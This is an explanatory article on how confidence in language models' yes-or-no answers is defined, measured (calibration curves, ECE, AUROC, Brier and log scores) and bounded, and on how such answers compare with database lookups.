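# Calibrated confidence in yes-or-no answers from language models

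## What confidence in a yes-or-no answer means and how it is checked

A language model is a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. People use these models to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a contract contains a non-compete clause, whether a message is spam, or whether two drugs interact. The reply may be a single word, and a "yes" looks the same whether the model gave it a slightly higher probability than "no" or a much higher one.

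Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that represents the chance that an answer is right. Any program can print such a number, so it needs to be checked. The standard check is to collect many answers given with a confidence of 0.8 and count how many were right. If about 80% were, the number can be trusted. This agreement between confidence and the frequency of right answers is called calibration.

### From a question to a word

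Language models work with tokens, pieces of text that are often short whole words such as "yes" and "no". Given a question, the model computes one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores, or logits, can be any real numbers, and a formula called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. With n tokens and scores z₁ to zₙ, token k gets

p(k) = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)).

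If "yes" has a score of 3, "no" has a score of 1, and these are the only two options, the probability of "yes" is e³ / (e³ + e¹), or 0.88, and the probability of "no" is 0.12. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, here 2, which equals the log-odds of "yes", ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. In practice, other tokens ("Yes", "It", "Probably") also get some of the probability. The two-way probability of "yes" is therefore its probability divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

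A probability is not yet a word. The program can take the likeliest token every time, or it can draw a token at random according to the probabilities. Random drawing usually comes with a setting called temperature, T, which divides all the scores before softmax. In the example, T = 0.5 doubles the difference between the scores and lifts "yes" to 0.98, while T = 2 halves it and brings "yes" down to 0.73. Near zero the likeliest token takes everything, and at very high temperatures all tokens become equally likely. Dividing by a positive number never changes which score is larger, so the likeliest answer stays the same at every temperature, a property that Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, put at the centre of their analysis. (Engineers also fit T to labelled questions in order to correct a model's confidence, which they call temperature scaling.)

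How often a program prints "yes" depends partly on the sampling temperature, T, which has nothing to do with the question. At T = 0.5, a program will print "yes" to this question about 98 times in a hundred, although the model's unaltered probability is 0.88.

### Where the number can come from

The most direct source of a confidence number is the token probability, which is the softmax value of the word "yes" or "no". A variant, P(True), is the probability of "True" when the model is asked whether a proposed answer is correct. Stated confidence, which papers call verbalised confidence, is a probability or phrase that the model writes when asked how sure it is. Sampled confidence is the share of repeated answers to the same question that agree. Recalibration adjusts any of these numbers with a formula fitted to questions whose answers are known. Dedicated training is meant to make the number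 right from the start. The trained model can be a text generator or what *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) calls a decision model, which returns probabilities over fixed answers and writes no text.

These numbers can differ for the same answer, but they can all be tested the same way, because every test needs only a confidence for each question and a verdict on whether the answer was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that most existing benchmarks already supply both. They also reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of capability scores for each family but no calibration figures.

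### The probability of "yes" is not the confidence in the answer

Confidence in a yes-or-no answer can mean the probability that a statement is true or the probability that the chosen answer is right. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) illustrates the difference with absinthe. If people are asked for the probability that "absinthe is a precious stone" is true, they can give any number from 0 to 1. If they first choose whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, and then give the probability that their choice is right, the number should be at least 0.5. A lower number would mean that the other choice was better.

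A yes-or-no model has both numbers as well. Write p for the probability of "yes". If the program takes the likeliest word, the confidence in the chosen answer is whichever is larger, p or 1 − p. A model with p = 0.1 answers "no" with a confidence of 0.9. (If the program samples, it will sometimes print the less likely word, and the confidence in that answer is then below 0.5.)

A calibration test can compare the probability of "yes", p, with the share of questions whose true answer is "yes", or compare confidence with the share of answers that were right. If a model gives p = 0.1 for each of 100 questions and the true answer to ten of them is "yes", it is perfectly calibrated on those questions. Its answer, "no", is right 90 times, so plotting p against the share of right answers puts a point at 0.1 across and 0.9 up, making the model look very underconfident. Over the full range of p, this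 mistake turns the straight diagonal of a perfectly calibrated model into a V with its lowest point at p = 0.5.

Even without the mistake, the two versions can give different results for the same answers. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, makes this point for problems with two classes, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) advises readers of any two-class calibration plot to check the axis labels. The difference matters for yes-or-no questions because the confidence version can hide a yes-bias, a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the question. For example, if a model gives p = 0.8 on 50 questions, of which 35 have the true answer "yes", and p = 0.2 on another 50, of which 5 do, its probability of "yes" is 0.1 too high in both groups. But all 100 answers have a confidence of 0.8, and 35 + 45 = 80 of them are right, so the calibration looks perfect. The model is overconfident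 by 0.1 when it answers "yes" and underconfident by 0.1 when it answers "no", and the two errors cancel.

Weather forecasts have shown both yes-bias and overconfidence. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City gave probabilities of rain that were too high across most of the range, which is a yes-bias. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspect the forecasters were hedging, since people more readily forgive a forecast of rain that doesn't come than a failure to warn them of rain that does. In a set of 4,138 forecasts from 1962, the low probabilities were too low and the high ones too high, which is overconfidence in both directions. Only a plot over the full range from 0 to 1 shows which of the two faults is present.

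### Calibration, the curve and the expected calibration error

The formal definition that machine learning uses comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, who tested classifiers of images and documents. A model is calibrated if, for every value c,

P(answer is right | confidence = c) = c.

Calibration is a property of a group of answers. A single wrong answer given with 0.7 confidence doesn't show that the model is miscalibrated, since three in ten such answers should be wrong.

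The idea is much older than neural networks. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, rated his confidence in each of 1,951 weather predictions and counted how many came true. He was right on 98.5% of those he marked as almost certain and 78.7% of those he marked as doubtful. Psychologists used the same check from the late 1950s, mostly with general-knowledge questions, and found that people tend to be overconfident, especially when the questions are hard.

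A calibration curve graphs Cooke's count. It groups answers with similar confidence into bins and plots the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. When the horizontal axis shows confidence in the chosen answer, points below the diagonal mean overconfidence and points above it mean underconfidence.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the curve down to one number. It is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the size of each group:

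ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |share right in b − average confidence in b|,

where n(b) is the number of answers in group b and N the total. Two psychologists, Adams and Adams, used essentially this formula in 1961 under the name of mean absolute discrepancy.

Here is a made-up test of 100 yes-or-no questions.

| Confidence | Questions | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
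| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 30 | 27 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.065. The model is somewhat overconfident in every group.

The analyst chooses the number of groups, and that choice can change the result. In this example, putting all 100 answers into one group leaves the gap at 0.065, since the average confidence is 0.765 and the share right is 0.70. The gap is unchanged only because the model is overconfident in all three groups. If it had been underconfident in one group, merging would have cancelled part of the error and made the model look better calibrated than it is.

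### A perfect score for a useless number

If we replaced the model's confidence with 0.70 for every one of the same 100 answers, they would all fall into one group. The group's average confidence would be 0.70, and its share of right answers would also be 0.70 because 70 of the 100 are right, so the ECE would be exactly 0.

The constant scores better than the model on this measure, but it can't help a user tell which answers are more likely to be right. With the model's original numbers, a user who acts only on the 30 answers at 0.95 gets 27 right. The constant gives no basis for choosing, and 30 answers picked at random will contain about 21 right ones. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, points out that a classifier that ignores its input can reach an ECE of zero. Easy tests can produce a milder form of this problem. If a model gets 97% of the questions right and attaches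 0.98 to every answer, its ECE is 0.01, but that doesn't measure whether the model can spot its own mistakes.

The constant lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The example has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,107 of them and ties in 666, so AUROC is (1,107 + 333) / 2,100, or 0.69. For the constant, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

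AUROC has the opposite weakness. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model can score reasonably well even when its confidences are far from its actual accuracy. If confidences of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 become 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, AUROC stays at 0.69 but the ECE rises to 0.27.

### Scores that reward an honest number

Meteorologists had met a related problem. A forecaster who knows the scoring formula may start playing to the formula and stop forecasting the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score meant to leave no room for this. In the form now common for two outcomes, the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

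Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where yᵢ is 1 if the event happened (or the answer was right) and 0 if not. Lower is better. Brier's own version adds up the squares for both outcomes, rain and no rain, and so gives figures twice as large.

A score is a proper scoring rule if forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the probability they believe. The proof for the Brier score takes two lines. Let a forecaster believe that the event has probability q, and report p. The expected score is

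q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

If a forecaster believes the answer is yes with probability q but reports p, the expected squared penalty (p − y)², where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = q, so the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty only by reporting q. This result depends on the squaring. With the plain distance |p − y|, the expected penalty is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which is a straight line in p, so a forecaster who believes 0.7 does best by reporting 1.

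The logarithmic score is also proper. It is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not, averaged over the questions, and again lower is better. Roitman works out both scores for an event with a true probability of 0.7. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.21 and an expected logarithmic score of 0.61. Reporting 0.9 raises them to 0.25 and 0.76, and reporting 0.5 raises them to 0.25 and 0.69. The two rules differ most at the extremes. A report of 0.99 for something that turns out false gets 0.98 on the Brier score, which has a maximum of 1, and 4.6 on the logarithmic score, which has no maximum. A report of exactly 1 that turns out false gets an infinite logarithmic score, which makes the average infinite however good the other answers are.

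For the 100 questions, the Brier score is 0.194, which is better than the 0.210 from a constant confidence of 0.70. The logarithmic score is also better, at 0.573 against 0.611. Both scores are the same whether they are calculated from the probability of "yes" or from the confidence in the chosen answer. For the Brier score, this is because (p − y)² does not change when p and y are replaced by 1 − p and 1 − y. Mixing the two kinds of probability ruins a calibration curve, but it does not affect these scores as long as each probability is paired with its own outcome.

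Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts. For the example they are

0.210 + 0.005 − 0.021 = 0.194.

The first part is the share right times the share wrong, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and depends only on how many answers are right. The second is the calibration error computed with squared gaps. The third, called resolution, is the average squared distance between each group's share of right answers and the overall 0.70, and it measures how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. In this example, poor calibration adds 0.005 to the score and resolution subtracts 0.021. Correcting the three confidences to 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90 would remove all of the calibration error but improve the score only to 0.189.

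Real language models show the same split. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers. It tested small, open-weight Qwen2.5 models on 842 short factual questions and maths problems, none of them yes-or-no questions. Stated confidence had about half the ECE (0.037 against 0.070), but it also had half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). It stayed close to the overall share of right answers, 28%, much as the constant 0.70 does above. Choosing a method by ECE alone would therefore have meant choosing the one that was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The size of these differences may not be the same for yes-or-no questions, where blind guessing on a balanced set gets half the answers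 right, but ECE can mislead in the same way because the arithmetic is the same in any format.

### How many questions a test needs

An ECE of 0.065 on 100 questions is hardly evidence of miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated model that gave the same three confidences to the same numbers of questions would have an ECE of about 0.05 on average by chance, because the share of right answers in a group of 30 or 40 varies by several percentage points. The formula takes absolute values, so chance deviations in different groups cannot cancel out.

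Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a badly calibrated forecaster, who gives 0.2 where 0.35 would be right and 0.8 instead of 0.7. Preliminary results suggested that on a test of 100 items, such a forecaster could look perfectly calibrated as often as half the time. Estimating a share near 0.8 to within five percentage points either way, at the 95% confidence level, takes roughly 250 answers in that confidence group.

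## Whether a text generator can be certain of an answer

"The program is certain that the answer is yes" can mean that it prints "yes" every time, that the model gives "yes" a probability of 1, or that "yes" is certainly true. None of these claims implies the next. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and the program always picks the most likely word, it prints "yes" every time. If "yes" is the only word available, its probability is 1, but the program is still wrong on half of a set of questions split evenly between yes and no answers.

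### Asking the same question again

Greedy decoding picks the most likely word, so it involves no random draw. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the output then repeats as long as the model, prompt, decoding settings and numerical environment stay the same.

The numerical environment often changes. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ leaves 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 leaves 0.1. A server with many users processes their requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The scores for one user's question therefore depend slightly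 on how busy the server is.

In long texts these small differences add up. Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City. When the company switched to calculations whose order does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of AI agents doing clinical tasks, points to the same cause. At temperature zero, every set of 20 repeats gave identical texts when the server handled one request at a time. When the server was also handling other requests, four of twelve sets contained more than one text. The amount of variation differs widely between commercial services. In *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026),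 120 runs of each model at temperature zero, 20 for each of six patients or clients, gave 120 different texts from GPT-4.1, 84 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 33 from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A yes-or-no answer has far less room to vary than a longer response. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on 250 two-option questions about whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature zero. The share of questions with the same answer in all ten runs ranged from 84.8% for Mixtral-8x7B to 99.6% for GPT-4o, although the full text was the same for only 46% to 86% of questions. Mixtral was right in some runs and wrong in others on about 13% of the questions. On college maths questions with four options, the share with the same answer in all ten runs ranged from 7% to 89%.

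Newer models still vary in their answers to the same prompt, but it is harder to tell how much they vary at temperature zero. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent 70 prompts to seven commercial models, each through two services, five times a day on two days. Each prompt asked whether a device's documents met a requirement, with three possible labels: satisfied, not satisfied or cannot determine. Twelve of the fourteen combinations of model and service changed their label for at least one prompt. Eight of the fourteen rejected the temperature setting and four ignored it. The only model that ran at temperature zero, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its label within a day on 4 of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's service and on none through Amazon's.

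Suzuki, whose company built a repeatable alternative, also ran the open-weight model Gemma 4 with calculations that do not depend on the batch. All 700 outputs were byte-for-byte identical to the first output for the same prompt. Without these calculations, and with eight requests arriving at a time, the label changed on 5 of 70 prompts. Even with them, the system was repeatable only on one type of chip. On another, 30 of 650 labels changed although the prompts were identical.

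How easily an answer changes depends on how close the two words are. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, repeated prompts 50 times on small open-weight models and recorded the token probabilities. These moved noticeably between 0.1 and 0.9 and hardly at all near 0 or 1, although the scores behind them moved by similar amounts everywhere. The explanation is in the softmax formula. With two words it becomes

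p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ),

where d is the score of "yes" minus the score of "no". The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. If rounding raises d by 0.1, a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.525, but a probability of 0.99 becomes only 0.991.

With greedy decoding, the printed word changes only when d, the log-odds of "yes" over "no", changes sign. So if a one-word answer flips between runs at temperature zero, the two words were nearly tied. An answer that never flips is much less informative. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6, d is 0.41, and a shift of 0.1 cannot reverse it, so the program prints "yes" every time even though the model favors it only slightly. If a model writes out its reasoning first, a near-tie anywhere in the reasoning can change the rest of the text, and the final word may then flip even if it had a probability close to 1 in every run.

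### Whether the probability can be exactly 1

In theory, a text generator cannot be certain of an answer. The exponential of a finite number is always above zero, so softmax gives every token some probability. With only two tokens, the higher-scoring one gets a probability of about 0.999 if its score is 6.9 higher than the other's, and about 0.999999 if it is 13.8 higher. Each additional nine requires a further lead of about 2.3, and only an infinite lead would give a probability of 1.

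Training also discourages exact certainty. In pretraining, the first stage, a program adjusts the model to predict a large body of text and uses the logarithmic score to grade its prediction of each next token. Raising the probability of the right token from 0.999999 to 1 improves the score by only 0.000001, while the penalty for being certain of a wrong token is unlimited, so the gain is never worth the risk.

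In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) make the obvious point that a model which gives every possible text a nonzero probability must sometimes produce a false one. They add that if the probability of false text is small enough, the errors will be rare and matter little.

In practice, computers do round some probabilities to exactly 0 or 1. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the largest value below 1 is about 0.996. If a program stores probabilities in this format, anything above about 0.998 rounds to 1. In the more precise 32-bit format, the probability rounds to 1 once the top score leads by about 17.

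Sampling filters can make an answer certain. A common one, top-p sampling, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set share, such as 0.9, and removes the rest. If the share is 0.9 and "yes" has a probability of 0.92, "yes" is the only token left, and the program prints it with probability 1.

When decoding settings give a word a probability of 1, that word is certain to appear, but this is only weak evidence that the answer is correct. A filter set at 0.9, for example, raises token probabilities of 0.92 and 0.9999 to the same value, 1. A model can also write "100%" when asked how sure it is, and wrong answers often have token probabilities above 0.99.

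The better argument for certainty is that some answers can be proved. Kalai and Vempala give the example that 572 is less than 120,523. A model might give "yes" a probability of 0.97, but the answer would still be certain because anyone can check it by a rule. If the program runs a calculator and prints the result, that answer deserves a confidence far closer to 1 than the model's own probability. The remaining risk is that the model misread the question or passed the wrong numbers to the calculator.

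### The evidence needed for 99.9%

Most questions have no such check, and a claim to be 99.9% sure then has to rest on a record of past answers. Suppose a program answers n questions, drawn independently from the kind it will meet in use, and makes no mistakes. If its true error rate is e, the chance of a flawless run is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of e at which that chance falls to 5%:

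(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

An upper bound of 0.1% on the error rate requires about 3,000 answers with no errors. A claim of 99% requires about 300 such answers, and a claim of 99.99% requires about 30,000. Suzuki gives a smaller example, in which no label changed on any of 70 prompts. The exact upper limit was 4.2%, and the approximation 3/70 gives 4.3%.

This test is hard to pass. A program with an error rate of exactly 0.1% makes three mistakes in 3,000 answers on average and has only a 5% chance of making none. A program would need an error rate of about one in 28,000 to pass nine times out of ten. A single mistake doesn't rule out the claim, but it raises the number of answers needed to about 4,700.

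Only answers given with 99.9% confidence count toward the test. If a model is that confident in one answer out of ten, collecting 3,000 such answers takes 30,000 questions. The questions must be different, because asking one question 3,000 times measures the model's consistency rather than its accuracy. The result also holds only if the model stays the same after the test. In Suzuki's experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each prompt the same label in all five runs on each day, but one or two labels differed between the days, although the model's name had not changed.

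### Chance and ignorance

A probability of 0.5 can describe whether a fair coin will land heads, or whether 1,003 is a prime number, for someone who hasn't checked. The coin toss involves chance, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. The answer to the second question is fixed at "no", because 1,003 is 17 × 59. Uncertainty about a fixed fact comes from ignorance, and statisticians call it epistemic uncertainty.

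Calibration does not distinguish uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to missing knowledge. If half of a hundred coins land heads and half of a hundred unchecked numbers turn out to be prime, a forecaster who said 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated on both sets and gets the same Brier score, 0.25. The difference is that a few divisions can move the forecaster's confidence that 1,003 is prime to nearly 0 or 1, while studying a fair coin before the toss leaves the confidence in heads at 0.5.

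Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, point out that when a question has one known answer, a model's uncertainty almost always comes from a lack of knowledge. In ordinary text, uncertainty can also arise because several continuations would be suitable. For example, predicting the next word after "Vänern is the largest lake in" requires knowing a fact, but many continuations of "Vänern is" are equally good.

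"Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models" tries to separate a model's ignorance from the unpredictability of the text itself, using a large model as a stand-in for the truth. When a small model was unsure of the next token and the large one was almost sure, the small model's uncertainty was counted as ignorance. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the small model's internal activations, could then predict which tokens these were without access to the large model. Its AUROC was above 0.9 on Wikipedia articles and above 0.8 on other material such as computer code. The task was made easier by leaving out borderline cases, and it used free text rather than yes-or-no answers.

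Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question usually comes from a lack of knowledge. A model that gives 0.5 to a question about a contract or a drug interaction could usually do better if it knew more. Forecasts and ambiguous questions are exceptions. For example, someone who asks about "phones" may mean landlines, and knowing more about phones won't settle whether they do.

### Why base models must get some facts wrong

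Ignorance can also set a minimum error rate for a model. Two theorems give this minimum for base models, which have had pretraining but no further training. Both assume that the training text contains no errors.

Kalai and Vempala consider arbitrary facts that no rule can predict, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. Their argument starts from the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical result which says that the share of observations occurring exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the facts in the training text appear only once, about 20% of the facts in further text of the same kind will be absent from the training text. To match that rate, a calibrated model will devote about 20% of its statements to claims that were not in its training text. Nothing in the training text separates the true claims of this kind from the false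 ones, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

The formal bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training text, is

false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. It also assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. Calibration has an unusual meaning here. It compares how often the model produces a piece of information with how often that information occurs in real text, and does not involve a stated confidence.

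The theorem does not explain errors in arithmetic or on facts that appear many times in the training text, such as the titles of well-known articles. It also does not apply to yes-or-no questions, because the third term alone is 300 when there are as many facts as falsehoods.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that respond to questions and can reply "I don't know". They compared producing answers with recognising them. In the recognition test, half of the examples are valid responses from the training text and half are wrong responses picked at random. The model serves as a classifier by accepting every response whose probability is above 1/K, where K is the smallest number of wrong responses that any question has. Their bound is

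error ≥ 2 × misclassification − valid/invalid ratio − miscalibration.

The error is the probability that a response sampled from the model is wrong. Misclassification is the share of the test that the model gets wrong. The ratio is the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by K. Miscalibration is the difference between the share of the model's output that the classifier accepts and the share of the training text that it accepts.

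Suppose a person's birthday is not in the training text, and a model that must name a date gives each of 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cutoff is 1/364. Each date's probability, 1/365, is just below the cutoff, so the classifier rejects them all. It correctly rejects the wrong dates but also rejects the real one, so misclassification is 1/2. It accepts nothing from either source, so miscalibration is 0. The bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

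Miscalibration should be small in a real model. If it were large, multiplying all the probabilities above the cutoff by a common factor, and rescaling the rest so that the total stays 1, would improve the logarithmic score. Pretraining adjusts the model to make such improvements. A base model that never made an error would have to be badly calibrated in this sense, but pretraining pushes models toward better calibration.

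### When there are only two answers

The same formula gives nothing for a yes-or-no question. There is one right answer and one wrong answer, so K is 1 and the cutoff is a probability of 1. No probability is above 1, and the classifier rejects everything, whatever the model knows. Misclassification is therefore 1/2 and miscalibration is 0. The valid/invalid ratio is 1, and the bound becomes

error ≥ 2 × 1/2 − 1 − 0 = 0.

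That is true of any model. If "I don't know" also counts as a valid response, the ratio is 2 and the bound drops to −1.

Kalai and colleagues give a separate theorem for questions with exactly one right answer among a small number of choices and no option to abstain. With C choices,

error ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × best misclassification,

where the last term is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the same type can reach with any single cutoff. For C = 2 the bound is simply the best misclassification rate.

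The proof for two choices uses a cutoff picked at random between 0 and 1, so a word with probability p has a chance of p of exceeding it. If the model gives the wrong word a probability of w, the classifier accepts that word with a chance of w. The right word has a probability of 1 − w, so the classifier rejects it with a chance of w too. The classifier's average misclassification rate is therefore w, which is also the model's error rate on that question when the program samples. The best cutoff does at least as well as this average, so the model's error rate can't be lower than the best misclassification rate.

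One example is an old kind of model that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to finish "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". Both sentences end in "out of", so the model cannot tell them apart and must be wrong at least half the time. A modern model is in the same position if someone asks whether a stranger was born in the first half of the year and nothing in its training text bears on the answer.

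This bound has no term for miscalibration, so for yes-or-no questions the theorem shows only that a model which can't tell true answers from false ones will make errors, not that calibration causes them. Such a model can still be calibrated if it gives each answer a probability of 0.5 and is right half the time. The theorem also doesn't explain every error. If a model gives the right word a probability of 0.7 on every question, it is wrong 30% of the time when the program samples and never wrong when the program takes the most likely word. The bound is 0 in this case because a cutoff of 0.5 separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

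None of this makes errors inevitable for a finished system. Vempala (2025), in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, said that later training could in principle reduce them to zero, although tests that reward guessing work against this. Kalai and colleagues describe an error-free system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, passes sums to a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

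## How a generated answer compares with one looked up in a database

A database seems to offer the certainty that a language model lacks. The question "Was this person born before 1950?" is a good test of that because a program can answer it in at least three ways: querying a database, asking a language model to answer from memory, or giving the model a document to read.

### Three ways to answer the same question

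Suppose the database has one row per person and a column for the year of birth. A query follows fixed rules to select the row with a given identifier, read the year and check whether it is before 1950. But most users have a name rather than an identifier, and several people may share that name, so whoever chooses among them is estimating which person is meant.

When a model answers from memory, it estimates the scores for "yes" and "no", then follows fixed rules to apply softmax and choose the likelier word. It doesn't need to produce a date, which can be an advantage when no text gives the person's birthday. For example, someone who took a university degree in 1962 was almost certainly born before 1950. Memory is much weaker when the question is about the date itself. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if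 it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The third method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A search program ranks documents by how well they match the question, and the model reads the top few in its prompt before answering. The ranking formula is fixed, but the top document may be about someone else, and the model still has to pick out the birth date from the other dates in the text. A developer can leave part of the work to fixed rules by asking the model only for the birth year and using ordinary code to compare it with 1950.

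| Step | Database query | Model from memory | Model with a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the person | Rule with an identifier, estimate with a name | Estimate | Estimate |
| Finding the year | Rule | Estimate, or skipped | Estimate |
| Comparing it with 1950 | Rule | Estimate | Estimate, or rule if code does it |
| Source to check | The record and its reference | None | The document |

### What a lookup guarantees

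An unchanged database returns the same record every time it receives the same query, whereas a model's answer can change between runs. A user can also trace a database record to its source. For example, Wikidata, a public database edited by volunteers and automated scripts, gives each person a unique identifier and expects every entry to cite a primary source such as an obituary, according to *The disambiguation of people names in biological collections*. When a model answers from a retrieved document, the user can trace that document too, but has to check that the answer follows from it.

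A database record can still be false. Laouenan, Bhargava and colleagues (2022), in *A cross-verified database of notable people, 3500BC-2018AD*, compared Wikidata with seven language editions of Wikipedia. They found very few errors for the best-documented people but error rates of about 1% for the least known. Wikidata and Wikipedia disagreed about citizenship in 5% of cases.

The record may also be about the wrong person, or not about a real person at all. Laouenan and colleagues removed 34,562 duplicates from 4.7 million individuals, along with about 20,000 entries that Wikidata or Wikipedia listed as humans but that were fictional characters, animals, bands or events. A record can also be out of date, which hardly matters for a year of birth but matters a great deal for whether the person is still alive.

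### When a missing record counts as "no"

Sometimes the database has no record. Under the closed-world assumption, any statement missing from the database is treated as false, so the answer is "no". Under the open-world assumption, a missing statement may be true or false, so the answer is "unknown".

*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the closed-world and open-world assumptions with a small database that lists Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland and of nowhere else. Under the closed-world assumption, the database answers "no" when asked whether she was an Australian citizen, which is right, but it also answers "no" for France, where she was a citizen. Under the open-world assumption, it answers "unknown" in both cases. This avoids the mistake, but a database that treats every gap this way can never answer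 "no".

The closed-world assumption is reasonable where recording something makes it true, or nearly so. A company has a record of all its employees, and nobody becomes a student without enrolling. The assumption is wrong for databases that people or programs have compiled from the web. If such a database answers "no" to "Does Harvard have a physics department?", the most likely explanation is that the data is incomplete.

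Birth dates are an easier case because everyone has exactly one. If the record gives 1955, the answer to whether the person was born in another year is "no", without any assumption about missing data. If the record has no date, it is incomplete and gives no basis for answering "no".

Software can easily get this wrong. In SQL, the standard language for database queries, comparing a missing year with 1950 gives a third truth value, "unknown". Modern SQL's *The Three-Valued Logic of SQL* explains that a query must still either keep or reject each row, and a filter rejects rows for which the condition is unknown. In a demonstration by the database company EnterpriseDB (2023), a table has three rows containing "aa", "bb" and a missing value, and a query for rows that differ from "aa" returns only "bb". Similarly, a person with no recorded year of birth appears neither among those born before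 1950 nor among those born in 1950 or later, so a program that treats an empty result as "no" will answer "no" to both questions.

A missing record can still be evidence. How strong it is depends on the database's recall, r, the share of true facts that it contains. If the database contains no false facts, and a statement had a probability q of being true before the search, then

P(true | no record) = q(1 − r) / (1 − qr).

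If q = 0.5 and recall is 0.9, the statement has a 9% chance of being true, so confidence in "no" should be 0.91. If recall is instead 0.5, confidence in "no" should be only 0.67.

### An error budget

Suppose that the record is right with probability 0.99, that the program has matched it to the right person with probability 0.98, and that the model reads it correctly with probability 0.97. These figures are only illustrative, although the first agrees with the error rate that Laouenan and colleagues found for little-known people. If each is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all three succeed is

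0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.94.

An exact query has no reading step, so its figure is 0.97, or 0.99 if the user supplies the right identifier.

Because these errors are so rare, multiplying the figures gives about the right result even if the errors aren't independent. If the three failures never happen together, the chance of at least one is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.06, so the chance of none is 0.94. If they overlap as much as possible, the chance of none is 0.97.

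The budget leaves out wrong dates that still lead to the right yes-or-no answer. If half of the failures still produce a date on the correct side of 1950, the share of right answers rises from 0.94 to 0.97. A ten-year error doesn't change the answer for someone born in 1880, but a one-year error can reverse it for someone born in 1949.

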